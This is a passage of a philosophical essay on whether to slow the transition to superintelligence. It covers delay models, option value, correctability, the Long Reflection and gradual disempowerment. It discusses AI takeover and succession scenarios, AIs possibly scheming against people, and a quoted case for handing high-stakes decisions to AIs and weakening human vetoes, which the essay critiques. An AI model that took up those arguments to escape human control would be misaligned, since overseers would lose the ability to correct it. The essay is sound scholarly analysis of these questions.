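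The delays shorten again if life after the launch would be better than life now. If it would be twice as good, people who discount at 3 per cent should launch at once, instead of waiting 29 years, when the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. Further improvements have less and less effect, because the main concern is then to reach that future alive. Jonas would have questioned whether such a future would be better. He thought that a humanity which abolished death would also have to give up having children, and would lose the fresh eyes with which each generation sees the world.

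### A falling risk and new information

In the model behind these figures, people gain from waiting because the technology becomes safer. They know from the start how fast the risk will fall, so they can set the launch date on the first day and will learn nothing later that gives them a reason to change it. The delay therefore has no quasi-option value. The model is a good test of premise 5 where delay reduces risk, but not of the argument from irreversibility.

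We can add the prospect of learning to his simplest example. Suppose a launch is equally likely to kill everyone or be perfectly safe, and waiting will reveal which. Launching now gives each person an expected 700 years of life. Waiting lets people avoid a fatal launch, but they then get only the 40 years they would have had without superintelligence. Since the launch has an even chance of being fatal, the information adds an average of 20 years of life per person. But each year of waiting takes away an average of about 17 years, because about one person in 40 dies before a safe launch that might have saved her. So even perfect information justifies waiting only about 14 months.

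The option-value argument faces a serious challenge. If only people now alive count, and success would bring them 1,400 years of life, then staying as we are is not much better than dying at once. They would therefore gain little from information that lets us avoid disaster by staying as we are.

In Bostrom's later model, researchers test a finished system for danger, and the results could change the decision about when to launch. In one scenario, where such a system already exists, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, where safety work is faster after the first year or so, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15 to 17 per cent, because people who see good results no longer wait as long. People are better off with testing in both scenarios,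 so the prospect of learning can be a reason to launch sooner than a fixed timetable would allow.

The tests concern only whether the system would cause a catastrophe, so they provide no information about whether people would want to live in the world a successful launch created. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring long life and a higher quality of life, so his model leaves out the uncertainty about values in premise 2.

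### Whether a utilitarian should want delay

Bostrom told a reader that he would not argue that only existing people count. Many advocates of delay reject that view because they think the vast number of people who might live in the future makes even a small reduction in extinction risk worth a few years' wait.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that this reasoning is less utilitarian than it looks. Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end well-being on Earth, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might build their own civilisation. If those systems could flourish, the future would still contain enormous value. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species. He compares AI replacing humanity to the ordinary replacement of one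 generation by the next, though he agrees that it would be terrible for any humans killed in the process.

He accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay in other ways, such as by showing that AI systems would lack consciousness, would suffer, or would care less than humans about the well-being of others. But he finds little evidence for these claims in the usual arguments, and thinks an AI civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse. If we set future generations aside, people alive today have reason to want AI sooner, unless they think it is quite likely to kill them.

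Barnett is right about some of the arguments for precaution. Jonas openly refuses to trade away the existence or essence of humanity for anything, and a utilitarian cannot rule out such trades. But quasi-option value doesn't require any preference for humans. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and a future run by AI is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. The averages are equal, so a utilitarian who will never learn more has no reason to prefer either. If she could first find out what the AI future would be worth, she could choose it if the answer was 150 and choose the human future if it was 50, for an average of 125.

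If AI successors could as easily be better than us as worse, utilitarians have a reason to wait, provided that people can learn which is true and that humans can hand over power later but couldn't easily get it back. Barnett could still reply that nobody will learn enough about machine consciousness in any reasonable time. That would be a stronger objection, aimed at premise 3, than the charge of favouring our own species.

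### Comparing the two losses

Delay would permanently harm some people, so anyone who favours going slowly must show that the loss from a bad transition is worse or of a different kind. The most obvious difference is size, at least for anyone who gives later generations some weight. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving later generations out, since many people alive today care about those who will come after them.

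In the example where perfect information was worth a 14-month wait, even a modest allowance for later people makes it worth waiting up to about 58 years. Suppose we also count the people who would live over the next thousand years if the population stayed at its present size. That adds roughly 1,000 years of life for each person now alive, provided humanity survives. Launching at once is then worth 0.5 × 2,400, or 1,200 years, while waiting for the information preserves the extra 1,000 years in either case. The calculation assumes that extinction would leave nothing of value behind, which Barnett disputes, but it supports a long delay without counting trillions of future people.

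The losses also fall on different people, with those already old or ill bearing most of the harm from delay. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of almost 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60, but only about four months for someone with another ten. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

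A fatal launch, by contrast, would kill people who never wanted to take the risk. The comparison with heart surgery leaves this out, because a patient who chooses an operation risks only her own life. Averaging over everyone leaves it out too. Suppose a launch were certain to kill nine people in ten and give the tenth another 1,400 years. The average would be 140 years, more than three times what people now have left, yet few of us would think this average enough to justify the launch.

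Haggstrom would therefore require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that most people would accept even a small risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live a thousand years. Delay raises a consent problem too, because a dying woman has not agreed to give up a cure so that others can be safer. But she would usually be losing a benefit that nobody yet knows how to provide, while a fatal launch would take lives that people already have. That difference matters to those who think killing is worse than failing to save, but not to a strict utilitarian.

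Later generations could not bring back anyone who died during a delay. In this sense, the harm of waiting is as irreversible as any other, and each person lost is irreplaceable. But a generation that decided its ancestors had been too cautious could still make the transition, whereas one that inherited a bad and irreversible transition could not undo it. Sunstein distinguishes losing something irreplaceable from losing options. Delay mainly causes the first kind of loss, and a bad transition could cause both.

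That advantage disappears if a delay becomes permanent. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could turn into a lasting ban, or that people might postpone the launch again each time the date arrived. Even rational leaders could keep postponing it if each new group was healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work.

Something else could also destroy humanity while it waited. Suppose that wars, pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and that superintelligence would remove them. Over a 50-year delay, that risk would add up to about 4.9 per cent. If launching it now carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, the delay would improve humanity's chance of survival only if safety work reduced the launch risk to below about 16 per cent.

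Ordinary medicine could make waiting less harmful. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a finished system has a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the best delay is 1.3 years. If the death rate before the launch fell to the level he expects after it, the best delay would be 6.3 years, and almost 15 if people also discounted the future at half his usual rate. He adds that the medical breakthrough would not have to arrive first, because people who could see it coming would already have more time to spare. Anyone who wants a slow transition therefore has a reason to want fast progress against ageing, as long as it doesn't depend on the technology they hope to delay.

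## Keeping later correction possible, and who would do the correcting

Premise 4 is that people could and would act on what they learn during a delay. The base example assumed this, but real people might lack the power or the will to do so.

A society is correctable if it can find its mistakes and still has the power and the will to fix them. A society with few options can be more correctable than one with many. Suppose one country lets its citizens choose among ten kinds of enhancement but keeps poor health records, so doctors take 30 years to notice that the most popular kind is harmful. Another country allows only two kinds and discovers the same harm after 2 years. If the harm causes a loss of 5 units a year and removing the enhancement causes a one-time loss of 20, the first country loses 170 units and the second loses 30.

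### Popper and Collingridge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case for correctable reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineers, who rebuild a whole society to fit a blueprint, with piecemeal engineers, who look for the worst present evils and change one institution at a time. If a single reform fails, the damage is limited and people can usually tell what caused it, which they can't do when everything changes at once.

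Popper added that rebuilding a society takes a long time and puts great power in a few hands. The people in charge are then likely to suppress complaints, including those from which they would have learned of their mistakes, and their successors may not share the original ideal. He also thought that political philosophers should have asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato.

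The technology policy scholar David Collingridge applied Popper's ideas to his field in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1908, governments could have reshaped the motor car with little trouble, but nobody could foresee what it would do to the air or to cities.

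Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition of a corrigible decision: if it is wrong, the mistake does little damage, and people can discover the mistake and repair the damage quickly and cheaply.

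In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list several things that Collingridge thought made correction harder. Competitors can become so focused on winning a race along one path that nobody explores the others. Experts who depend on a technology may protect it from criticism. Large projects with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations, leave people committed to a mistake for years. Collingridge also noticed that a forecast can fulfil itself. Planners who expect demand for electricity to grow build more power stations, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast appears to have been right. A government that handed work to machines because it expected human skills to become obsolete might confirm its own forecast in the same way.

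Croy objects that every decision closes some options and opens others, so the number of options is always practically infinite and nobody can sensibly maximise it. People can try to maximise the number of desirable options, but that requires predicting which ones they will want. Croy also objects that correctability costs money, and if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed, nobody can say how much to spend on it. A society with an urgent problem may reasonably accept a less flexible solution.

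Croy therefore recommends a weaker rule, that at least some of the technologies under development should be correctable. This makes sense for power stations, because a bad design in one place doesn't prevent a good one elsewhere. It gives less protection against succession, since a single AI system that took control could prevent every alternative. Collingridge's stronger advice seems better there. Genus and Stirling report that he thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

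### Keeping the ability to steer

Bostrom extended this reasoning to humanity as a whole in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argued that if we are deeply unsure of our ultimate aims, we should preserve and if possible improve our ability to recognise value and to steer towards it. In his view, that requires a future humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely, and therefore requires preventing any existential catastrophe. He defines such a catastrophe as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or its permanent and drastic failure to achieve the good future it could have had.

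AI successors would also originate on Earth, so on this definition, whether succession is a catastrophe depends on whether the successors could recognise value and act on it. Human survival is not enough either, because a surviving humanity could be powerful and foolish. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects Bostrom's further principle that altruists should make reducing existential risk their only priority, on the grounds that people can substantially influence the long-term future in other ways.

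In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered whether people should ever be content to hand the world to an unaligned AI, meaning one that isn't trying to do what they want. Such an AI might still be what he called a good successor, which he would rather put in control of the world than accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction. According to *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, he concluded that an aligned AI would be preferable.

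Option value supports that conclusion even when the successor would probably do better than humans, just as it gave utilitarians a reason to wait. Suppose a future under human direction is worth 80, a good successor's future is worth 100 and a bad successor's is worth nothing. Handing over to an AI that is 90 per cent likely to be a good successor has an expected value of 90, so people who had to choose once and for all should do it. But if they build an aligned AI first, learn whether the successor is good and hand over only if it is, the expected value is (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 80) = 98.

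People with an aligned AI could also leave most of moral philosophy until later, but not the question of which AIs make good successors if somebody might hand over control to AIs before it is answered. Christiano thought it might be the most important question in moral philosophy for that reason. The image of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips can make the question look easier than it is. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that this stereotype explains much of people's confidence that unaligned AIs would create little of value.

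But an aligned AI keeps options open only for the people it obeys. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader, or give them loyalties that nobody can detect. A dictator with such a system would have more options than any ruler in history, while everyone else would lose theirs. Forethought suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. Like Popper's measures, these limit the damage a bad ruler can do without requiring anyone to identify a good one in advance.

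### The long reflection and viatopia

Some philosophers propose a period of history for keeping large decisions open. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggests that once humanity is safe from existential catastrophe, it should take its time before committing to any particular future. He calls this period the Long Reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes him describing people as "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us".

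William MacAskill, who developed the idea with Ord, once imagined ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. If humanity could last a billion years, that would take only 0.001 per cent of its time. But people now alive would not live to see the end of such a long wait.

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea, "viatopia", a society that is on course for an excellent future but hasn't yet settled on which one. A society can tell that it will want knowledge, peace and good ways of making decisions before it has chosen a future, just as a teenager with no career in mind can tell that an education will be useful. MacAskill contrasts this with Popper's approach of solving one urgent problem at a time, which may not tell us whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve institutions.

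The Long Reflection would probably come too late to help with the decision about AI. Ord places it after humanity has become safe, and by then people would almost certainly have built very capable AI, or failed to. They might still have to decide whether to alter their own minds or hand control to successors. Someone who argues for slowing down can still use the idea of a protected period for thought, but has to place it earlier, when the world is more dangerous.

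### Hanson's criticism

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) notes that Ord suggests a reflection of centuries or more, while others suggest tens of thousands of years or even a million. Hanson argues that irreversible change is normal, because many small choices by people who influence one another add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. To prevent this for centuries, somebody would need far more control over daily life than it takes to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks the result would deserve to be called "world government".

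He also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People who grew up in a static world would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it for ever. If ten blocs of countries each had a veto, and each was 90 per cent likely to agree to end it, the chance of all ten agreeing would be only about 35 per cent. With fifty blocs, it would be about 0.5 per cent.

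Collingridge wanted rival groups to share power, each with a veto, so that none could impose a technology on the others. Hanson's criticism shows that a veto protecting people from a bad transition can also prevent them from ending a bad pause.

One reply in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that even an endless reflection would be better than destruction by AI. That comparison is fair only if nothing less drastic would prevent the destruction. Another reply is that the reflection could allow changes that are merely hard to undo and forbid only those that are irreversible in principle. But that would forbid too little, since hardly anything except extinction is irreversible in principle.

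Listing the changes to forbid is also difficult. Treatments that extended life beyond 120 might change society irreversibly, but one participant in the discussion doubts that any government could ban them while funding research on Alzheimer's disease. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that limits on material progress might damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress, which were the reasons for waiting.

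Hanson's criticism succeeds against a general freeze lasting centuries. But he accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. A moratorium on heritable editing, or a rule against giving AI systems final authority over the law, would be such a delay.

### Laws that expire

One safeguard against an endless pause is to have it expire unless people renew it. Forethought recommends this for any major new law or institution, especially where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with rights for AI systems or the ownership of resources in space. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. Forethought says the temporary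 terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Requiring every bloc to agree to renew a pause also lets any one of them end it by refusing, however dangerous the transition still looks. Since an unnecessary pause is usually easier to correct than a bad transition, it may be sensible to let a simple majority extend a pause, but to require much wider agreement for the irreversible step itself.

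Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years. He based the figure on mortality tables, calculating that half of the adults alive when a law passed would die in roughly that time. Madison replied that a government that lapsed so often would lose public respect, and that people would fight over property whenever the laws protecting it expired.

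The transition could also undermine Jefferson's rule. If people's yearly risk of death fell enough to give an expected lifespan of 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's example, half of them would still be alive after about 970 years. Societies have often corrected old mistakes when a new generation took over, and a long-lived society would need another way to do so. AI systems that think much faster than humans would create the opposite problem, because 20 years might seem very long to them. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

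An expiry date on a law that gives power to AI systems helps only if people keep a workable alternative. If human judges had lost the skill to run the courts, voters would feel obliged to renew the law every time it was due to expire, and the AI systems would keep their power.

### Whether bad futures would contain the option

Bostrom and MacAskill's argument has an important weakness. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always choose later to let itself go extinct or, more realistically, to shrink its population. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that people in the worst futures would be very unlikely to have the power or the motivation to stop, because if they had both, their world would probably not be so bad.

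Rozendal (2019) argues in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* that a future humanity has a useful option only if it is both able and willing to change course when things look bad. That would require power, good coordination and concern for others, and a humanity with those traits would probably have a good future anyway, so the option exists mainly where it isn't needed. The option can also be dangerous, since a small group with the power to end humanity might do so even when the future looked excellent.

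The value of the option depends on how likely a bad future is to contain people able and willing to stop. Suppose humanity's future has a 60 per cent chance of being good and a 40 per cent chance of being bad, worth 100 and −120 as in the base example, and that people in a bad future could stop and bring its value to 0. If they would always do so, the option would be worth 0.4 × 120 = 48. If people able and willing to stop existed in half of good futures and half of bad ones, it would be worth 24. If they existed in 80 per cent of good futures but only 5 per cent of bad ones, they would still exist in half of all futures, but the option would be worth only 2.4.

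The objection is strongest against a plan to make the transition first and correct it afterwards. If the transition went wrong because AI systems had taken control or one group had seized power, those who wanted to correct the mistake would not be in charge. The essay also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's point that if people settled distant parts of space before thinking carefully about what they wanted, the distances between settlements could make it much harder for them to agree on anything later.

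The objection counts less against a delay, because people would then use the option before the change, while they still resembled us and still held power. But they would have to refuse a bad transition after learning that it was bad. If the chance of this is s, waiting is worth 12 + 48s in the base example. For waiting to be the better choice, s must be above about 21 per cent, the same threshold as for the chance that research would produce an answer. A general impression that governments usually respond to evidence doesn't show that s is this high. If the most likely cause of a bad transition is a reckless government, that government is also unlikely to heed the warning.

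Rozendal's argument leaves out honest mistakes. Able, well-meaning people could hand the world to machines they mistakenly believed were conscious, and they would stop if they found out in time. Suppose that a quarter of bad transitions would come from such mistakes, that people would always correct these once they knew, and that the rest would go ahead regardless. Waiting would then be worth 24, slightly more than going now, so the objection removes most of the option's value but not all of it.

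Lukas Gloor, whom the essay also quotes, reaches a similar judgment about preventing extinction. He thinks it would be a mistake to leave the problem of future suffering to our descendants, because most of it would come from events that slip out of control rather than from careful decisions. He still grants that option value makes preventing extinction much more important, partly because later people will know more and may notice considerations nobody has thought of yet.

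Anyone who wants a slow transition should therefore spend some of the delay working on institutions. In the base example, raising s from 25 to 50 per cent would add 12 to the value of waiting, which is as much as the delay would be worth if nobody learned anything.

### Whether later people would share our values

Even a free and capable later humanity might not make the choice we would want. A reader commented on the same essay that the argument from option value works best when the person who keeps an option open will also be the one to use it. Humanity as a whole has different values from any one of its members. The reader imagined machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first pause to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, and this reflection would not reassure us.

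We can use the formula for a fallible report to measure this problem because, from our point of view, a successor with different values is like an adviser who is sometimes wrong. Let q now be the chance that later people, knowing all the facts, would reach the verdict we would have reached. Waiting is again worth 108q − 48, so it beats going now only if they would agree with us at least 65 per cent of the time.

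This gives a reason to prefer short delays. Suppose people expect 95 per cent agreement with the next decision-makers, and expect the excess over 50 per cent, the level of a coin toss, to shrink by about 1 per cent a year. Agreement would fall below 65 per cent after about 110 years. Waiting longer than that would not be worthwhile even if it had no greater drawbacks than a short wait. Nobody knows how fast values change, but a delay of several decades is much easier to defend on these grounds than one of 10,000 years.

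The calculation unfairly treats every disagreement as an error by later people. Few of us would want someone from 1700 to have had the final say about slavery. If our descendants disagree with us because they have learned new facts or found better arguments, we have reason to want them to overrule us. Bostrom's argument starts from this uncertainty about our aims.

So it matters how later people come to change their minds. We have much more reason to trust a change that follows open argument among people free to disagree than one produced by propaganda, competition, or an enhancement that makes people content with whatever they have. Under these conditions, the argument still holds against the objection for someone who is unsure of her own values, but it is weaker for someone who is confident of unusual ones. Someone certain that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness,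 for example, may expect most of humanity to go on disagreeing with her however long it reflects.

### Handing the decision to reflective AIs

If later humans would often lack the wisdom or will to correct their mistakes, perhaps AI systems should do it. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments.

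The case is that AIs could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid change. Almost every past society did things that we now find appalling, so it would be surprising if ours avoided serious moral error. People also tend to ignore moral conclusions that they find strange or inconvenient. For example, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if a superintelligent adviser said wild animal suffering was among the world's worst problems, most people would probably carry on as before.

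The stakes could be enormous because ethical theories disagree sharply about which future is best. On one theory, the best world has the most total well-being, even if each life in it is barely worth living. On another, an extra life improves the world only if it is well above barely worth living, so the first theory's best world could be worse than an empty one. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which nobody deliberately pursued a reasonable set of values would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future.

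The proposal sets strict conditions. People would first need strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming against them. The AIs would have to be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences and be unwilling to fix their current values permanently. They would also have to prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then make large decisions jointly with humans for a period. Meeting these conditions would take time, so the proposal supports some delay before a handover. But Bentham's Bulldog worries that measures to prevent a handover in the short term would make it less likely that one ever happens.

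A natural objection to handing power to AI is that the handover would be irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control could be just as hard to escape, since humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. On this view, it is unclear why power held by humans, who may later pass it to AI, would be any safer than power held by AI, which may later pass it back.

But the two positions are not equally easy to leave, just as a delay and a bad transition are not. After a handover, humans could get power back only if the AIs agreed or if humans had kept an independent means of taking it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which humans could resume control after an early handover. This would be valuable, but it would protect people only while the AIs chose to obey the law or humans could enforce it. The same is true of the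 suggested compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs direct the rest of the universe.

Values might also change no matter who is in charge. Bentham's Bulldog argues that humanity must either lock in its present values, which would be terrible, or let them drift, which will make the distant future look alien to us anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects reflective AIs just because they might reach unfamiliar conclusions, but it doesn't show that people should give up the power to object while the change is under way.

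Humans could keep a veto over what AIs propose. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. But in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and we know that Carlsen wants to win. The case for a veto depends on how likely the AI is to have the wrong goal and how much harm that would do.

Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals, of which 95 are good, with a gain of 1 each, and 5 are bad. Humans with a veto block half of the bad proposals but also a fifth of the good ones. They give up a gain of 19 to stop 2.5 bad proposals, so the veto is worthwhile if a bad proposal would do at least 7.6 times as much harm as a good one would do good. Many irreversible decisions could meet that condition, but few everyday ones would. A veto that covered only irreversible decisions would therefore keep most of the protection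 and give up much less of the benefit.

Bentham's Bulldog also replies that people would tend to block the proposals that mattered most, because those would offend them most. If the blocked proposals were worth 10 each instead of 1, a bad decision would have to do 76 times as much harm to justify the veto. But people could reconsider a proposal they had wrongly blocked, as long as the opportunity remained, whereas they could not undo an irreversible one they had wrongly allowed.

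This depends on whether people could tell that the AIs were good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether they consider the AIs better than the best humans. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is clever, but they have no agreed answers to test an AI against, so they could rate an AI highly even if its conclusions were wrong.

The case for reflective AIs is about who should rule. Popper thought that even an excellent answer to that question would leave open the more important one of how to limit the damage if people chose the wrong rulers. The proposal's closest thing to such a safeguard is a rule that leading AI models from rival companies must agree before they act. If three models each had a 10 per cent chance of supporting a terrible plan, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would support it would be one in a thousand.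 If they had all learned the same mistake from the same human writing, the chance would still be one in ten.

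## Whether a slow change is easier to reverse than a fast one

The case for slowing change depends partly on whether people can stop or undo a slow change more easily than a fast one. In history, some slow changes have been reversible and others have not, and the same is true of fast changes.

The United States banned alcohol in January 1920 and lifted the ban in December 1933, so that change was fast and reversible. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States exploded an atomic bomb less than seven years later. Governments can dismantle the bombs, but the knowledge of how to build them would remain. Foot-binding spread through China over most of a thousand years, yet the Chinese largely abandoned it within a few decades in the early twentieth century, though this could not help women whose feet were already deformed. Farming also spread slowly, but abandoning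 it now would cause mass starvation.

### How farming became permanent

People took up farming independently at least six to ten times. This is puzzling because early farming often returned fewer calories than foraging for the same effort. *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024) attributes the change to population density. A few foragers in a rich valley live well, but each additional forager finds less food, while each additional farmer gets about as much as the last as long as there is plenty of unused land. Once the population is dense enough, people therefore get more food by doing a little farming alongside foraging.

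At that stage people could still go back, and some did. But farmland feeds far more people than wild land of the same size. Once there were more people than wild food could support, they could not all return to foraging. Lenton and Scheffer call this a "ratchet effect".

In a hypothetical valley, wild food can feed 100 people and farming can feed 500. While only 80 people live there, they can try farming and give it up after a bad harvest. If their numbers grow by 0.1 per cent a year, they will pass 100 after about 220 years. From then on, a return to foraging would force some of them to leave or starve. Someone who lived through the first 50 years would see the population rise from 80 to 84. At half that growth rate, the population would take about 450 years to pass 100, but foraging would still feed only 100 people.

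A limit on their numbers would have kept the change reversible, whereas a limit on how fast they grew would only have delayed the point at which it became irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast a fixed ceiling with a speed limit. When a change becomes irreversible at a certain level, the ceiling is the better safeguard, provided someone knows what that level is.

Domestication was often very slow. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* reports that people in northern China were cultivating millet by at least 8300 BC, but that grain size began increasing faster only some time after 6500 BC, about 1,800 years or 70 generations later, as permanent settlements became more common. Archaeologists still disagree about whether domestication in the Fertile Crescent was rapid and local or slow and scattered, and Brown (2018) notes in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*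 that the prevailing view has shifted back and forth since Darwin. If it was rapid there, the difference in pace hardly affected the outcome, because farming became permanent in both regions.

Farming also encouraged the population growth that made it permanent. Settled parents could have larger families than parents who were always moving, and children could do useful work on a farm. *A model of long-term population growth* reports that births and deaths must have moved back towards balance within a few centuries, but by then there was already a larger population to feed. Dense farming populations also tended to spread into foragers' territory, so people who had never chosen to farm could lose the land they needed to keep foraging.

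### How reversible steps add up

A slow change can become irreversible even if each step could be reversed on its own. Suppose a government hands ten tasks to machines, one at a time. Taking back the first would cost 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 10, because the later tasks are more complicated. No single reversal costs more than 10, but taking back all ten costs 55. If people would pay at most 30 to undo the whole change, it becomes irreversible with the eighth task, which brings the total to 36. They don't notice this when they hand over that task, because they consider only the 8 units it would cost to take that one back.

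Dependence makes a change even harder to reverse. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system but have no other way of doing the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends asking whether people could take back a delegated task in practice, rather than whether they have a nominal right to. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would be so expensive, compared with using AI, that no institution could justify it. Where that threshold lies is an open question.

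People who stop practising a skill also lose it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study in which students who had used the AI model GPT-4 freely scored 17 per cent lower than other students in exams taken without it. After experienced doctors in another study had used AI for twelve weeks to find precancerous growths in the bowel, their detection rate without it was 21 per cent lower than before.

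In Park and colleagues' model, people relearn a skill through practice at a rate proportional to (H + ε)(1 − H). H is the skill they have left, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a small allowance, set at 0.01, for what education can restore. Under this formula, a society that has kept half of its skill returns to 90 per cent in about a third of the time it would need from nothing.

Park and colleagues write that a society might need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation. Their estimate of how fast people learn, taken as a yearly rate, implies about 500 years for a society starting from nothing. But schools teach children from nothing in about a decade, as long as somebody still knows how to teach, so the claim is more plausible for skills that have no surviving teachers. Park and colleagues' model also predicts a sudden collapse of human skill once AI reaches about 85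 per cent of expert ability, but they call this a hypothesis that existing data do not yet support.

Handing over work to AI more slowly can protect people's skills, but only if the AI is not too good. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who improves at tasks she does herself, forgets how to do those she delegates, and delegates more whenever the AI's work is better than her own. She ends up either skilled and independent or unskilled and dependent, and small differences at the start can decide which. In one example, she starts with a skill of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and delegates 30 per cent of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. The AI improves her results at first, but she comes to rely on it before she can overtake it, and her skill eventually falls towards zero.

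If she changed her habits a tenth as fast, the same equations would give the opposite result, because practice would raise her skill above 0.5 while she was still doing most of the tasks herself. But no pace would be slow enough if the AI's skill were above about 0.54, the most she can reach while delegating 30 per cent. She would keep finding its work better than hers and keep delegating more.

Slowness can also make a loss harder to see. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of its own careers as normal. People would probably notice if they lost 63 per cent of an ability in ten years. If the ability declines by 1 per cent a year, the same loss takes a century. People lose about a quarter of the ability over a 30-year career, and hardly anyone alive at the end of the century remembers how strong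 it was at the start.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for dependence that people experience as a preference. It applies only if a person wants to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided, and denies or plays down the loss. Someone who knows she has forgotten long division and is happy with her calculator doesn't meet the last condition, so she could still tell a government what it would have to teach again to reverse the change.

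### Drifting into a large decision

In her mid-1980s essay *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished two ways people make the largest decisions of their lives. A person opts if she knowingly makes a choice that she can't take back and that will change her basic beliefs and desires. The life she rejected stays in her mind, and she may use it to judge the one she chose. A person drifts if she makes a series of decisions that each seem ordinary, and sees only afterwards that together they settled the course of her life. People can drift into marriages, careers and even lives of crime.

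Someone who drifted into a change never rejected an alternative, so she may have nothing in mind to go back to. She also had no occasion to ask whether the whole change was a good idea. Ullmann-Margalit adds that the drifter may have been deceiving herself if an informed observer could have seen where the first step led.

Yet she also recommends small steps to avoid committing blindly. A woman unsure about marrying a man can live with him first, and an academic with an offer from a foreign university can teach there for a term. So the same steps can be a sensible trial or a way of committing oneself without noticing. Living together is more likely to be a trial if the woman keeps her old flat and the couple have agreed on a date to decide.

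Ullmann-Margalit wrote only about personal decisions, excluding those that officials make for other people. Societies probably drift more easily than individuals, because the steps are spread among many people. A couple can at least discuss where things are going, but when thousands of companies each automate one more department, none of them is deciding whether humans should keep running the economy.

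### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through gradual change, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. If AI took over this work, governments and companies would have less reason to respond to what people wanted. The paper compares the result to states that live off oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

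They offer several reasons why people might not stop the process even if they noticed it. A company or country that kept humans in charge would lose ground to competitors that didn't. Students and employers would stop investing in skills that they expected machines to take over, which would make the machines more necessary. The economy might also be growing fast, so people would see no warning in the usual statistics.

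A remedy in one area could also weaken people in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food. But they would depend on a government that no longer needed taxes from their work. Human police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so replacing them with obedient machines would also weaken protest. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

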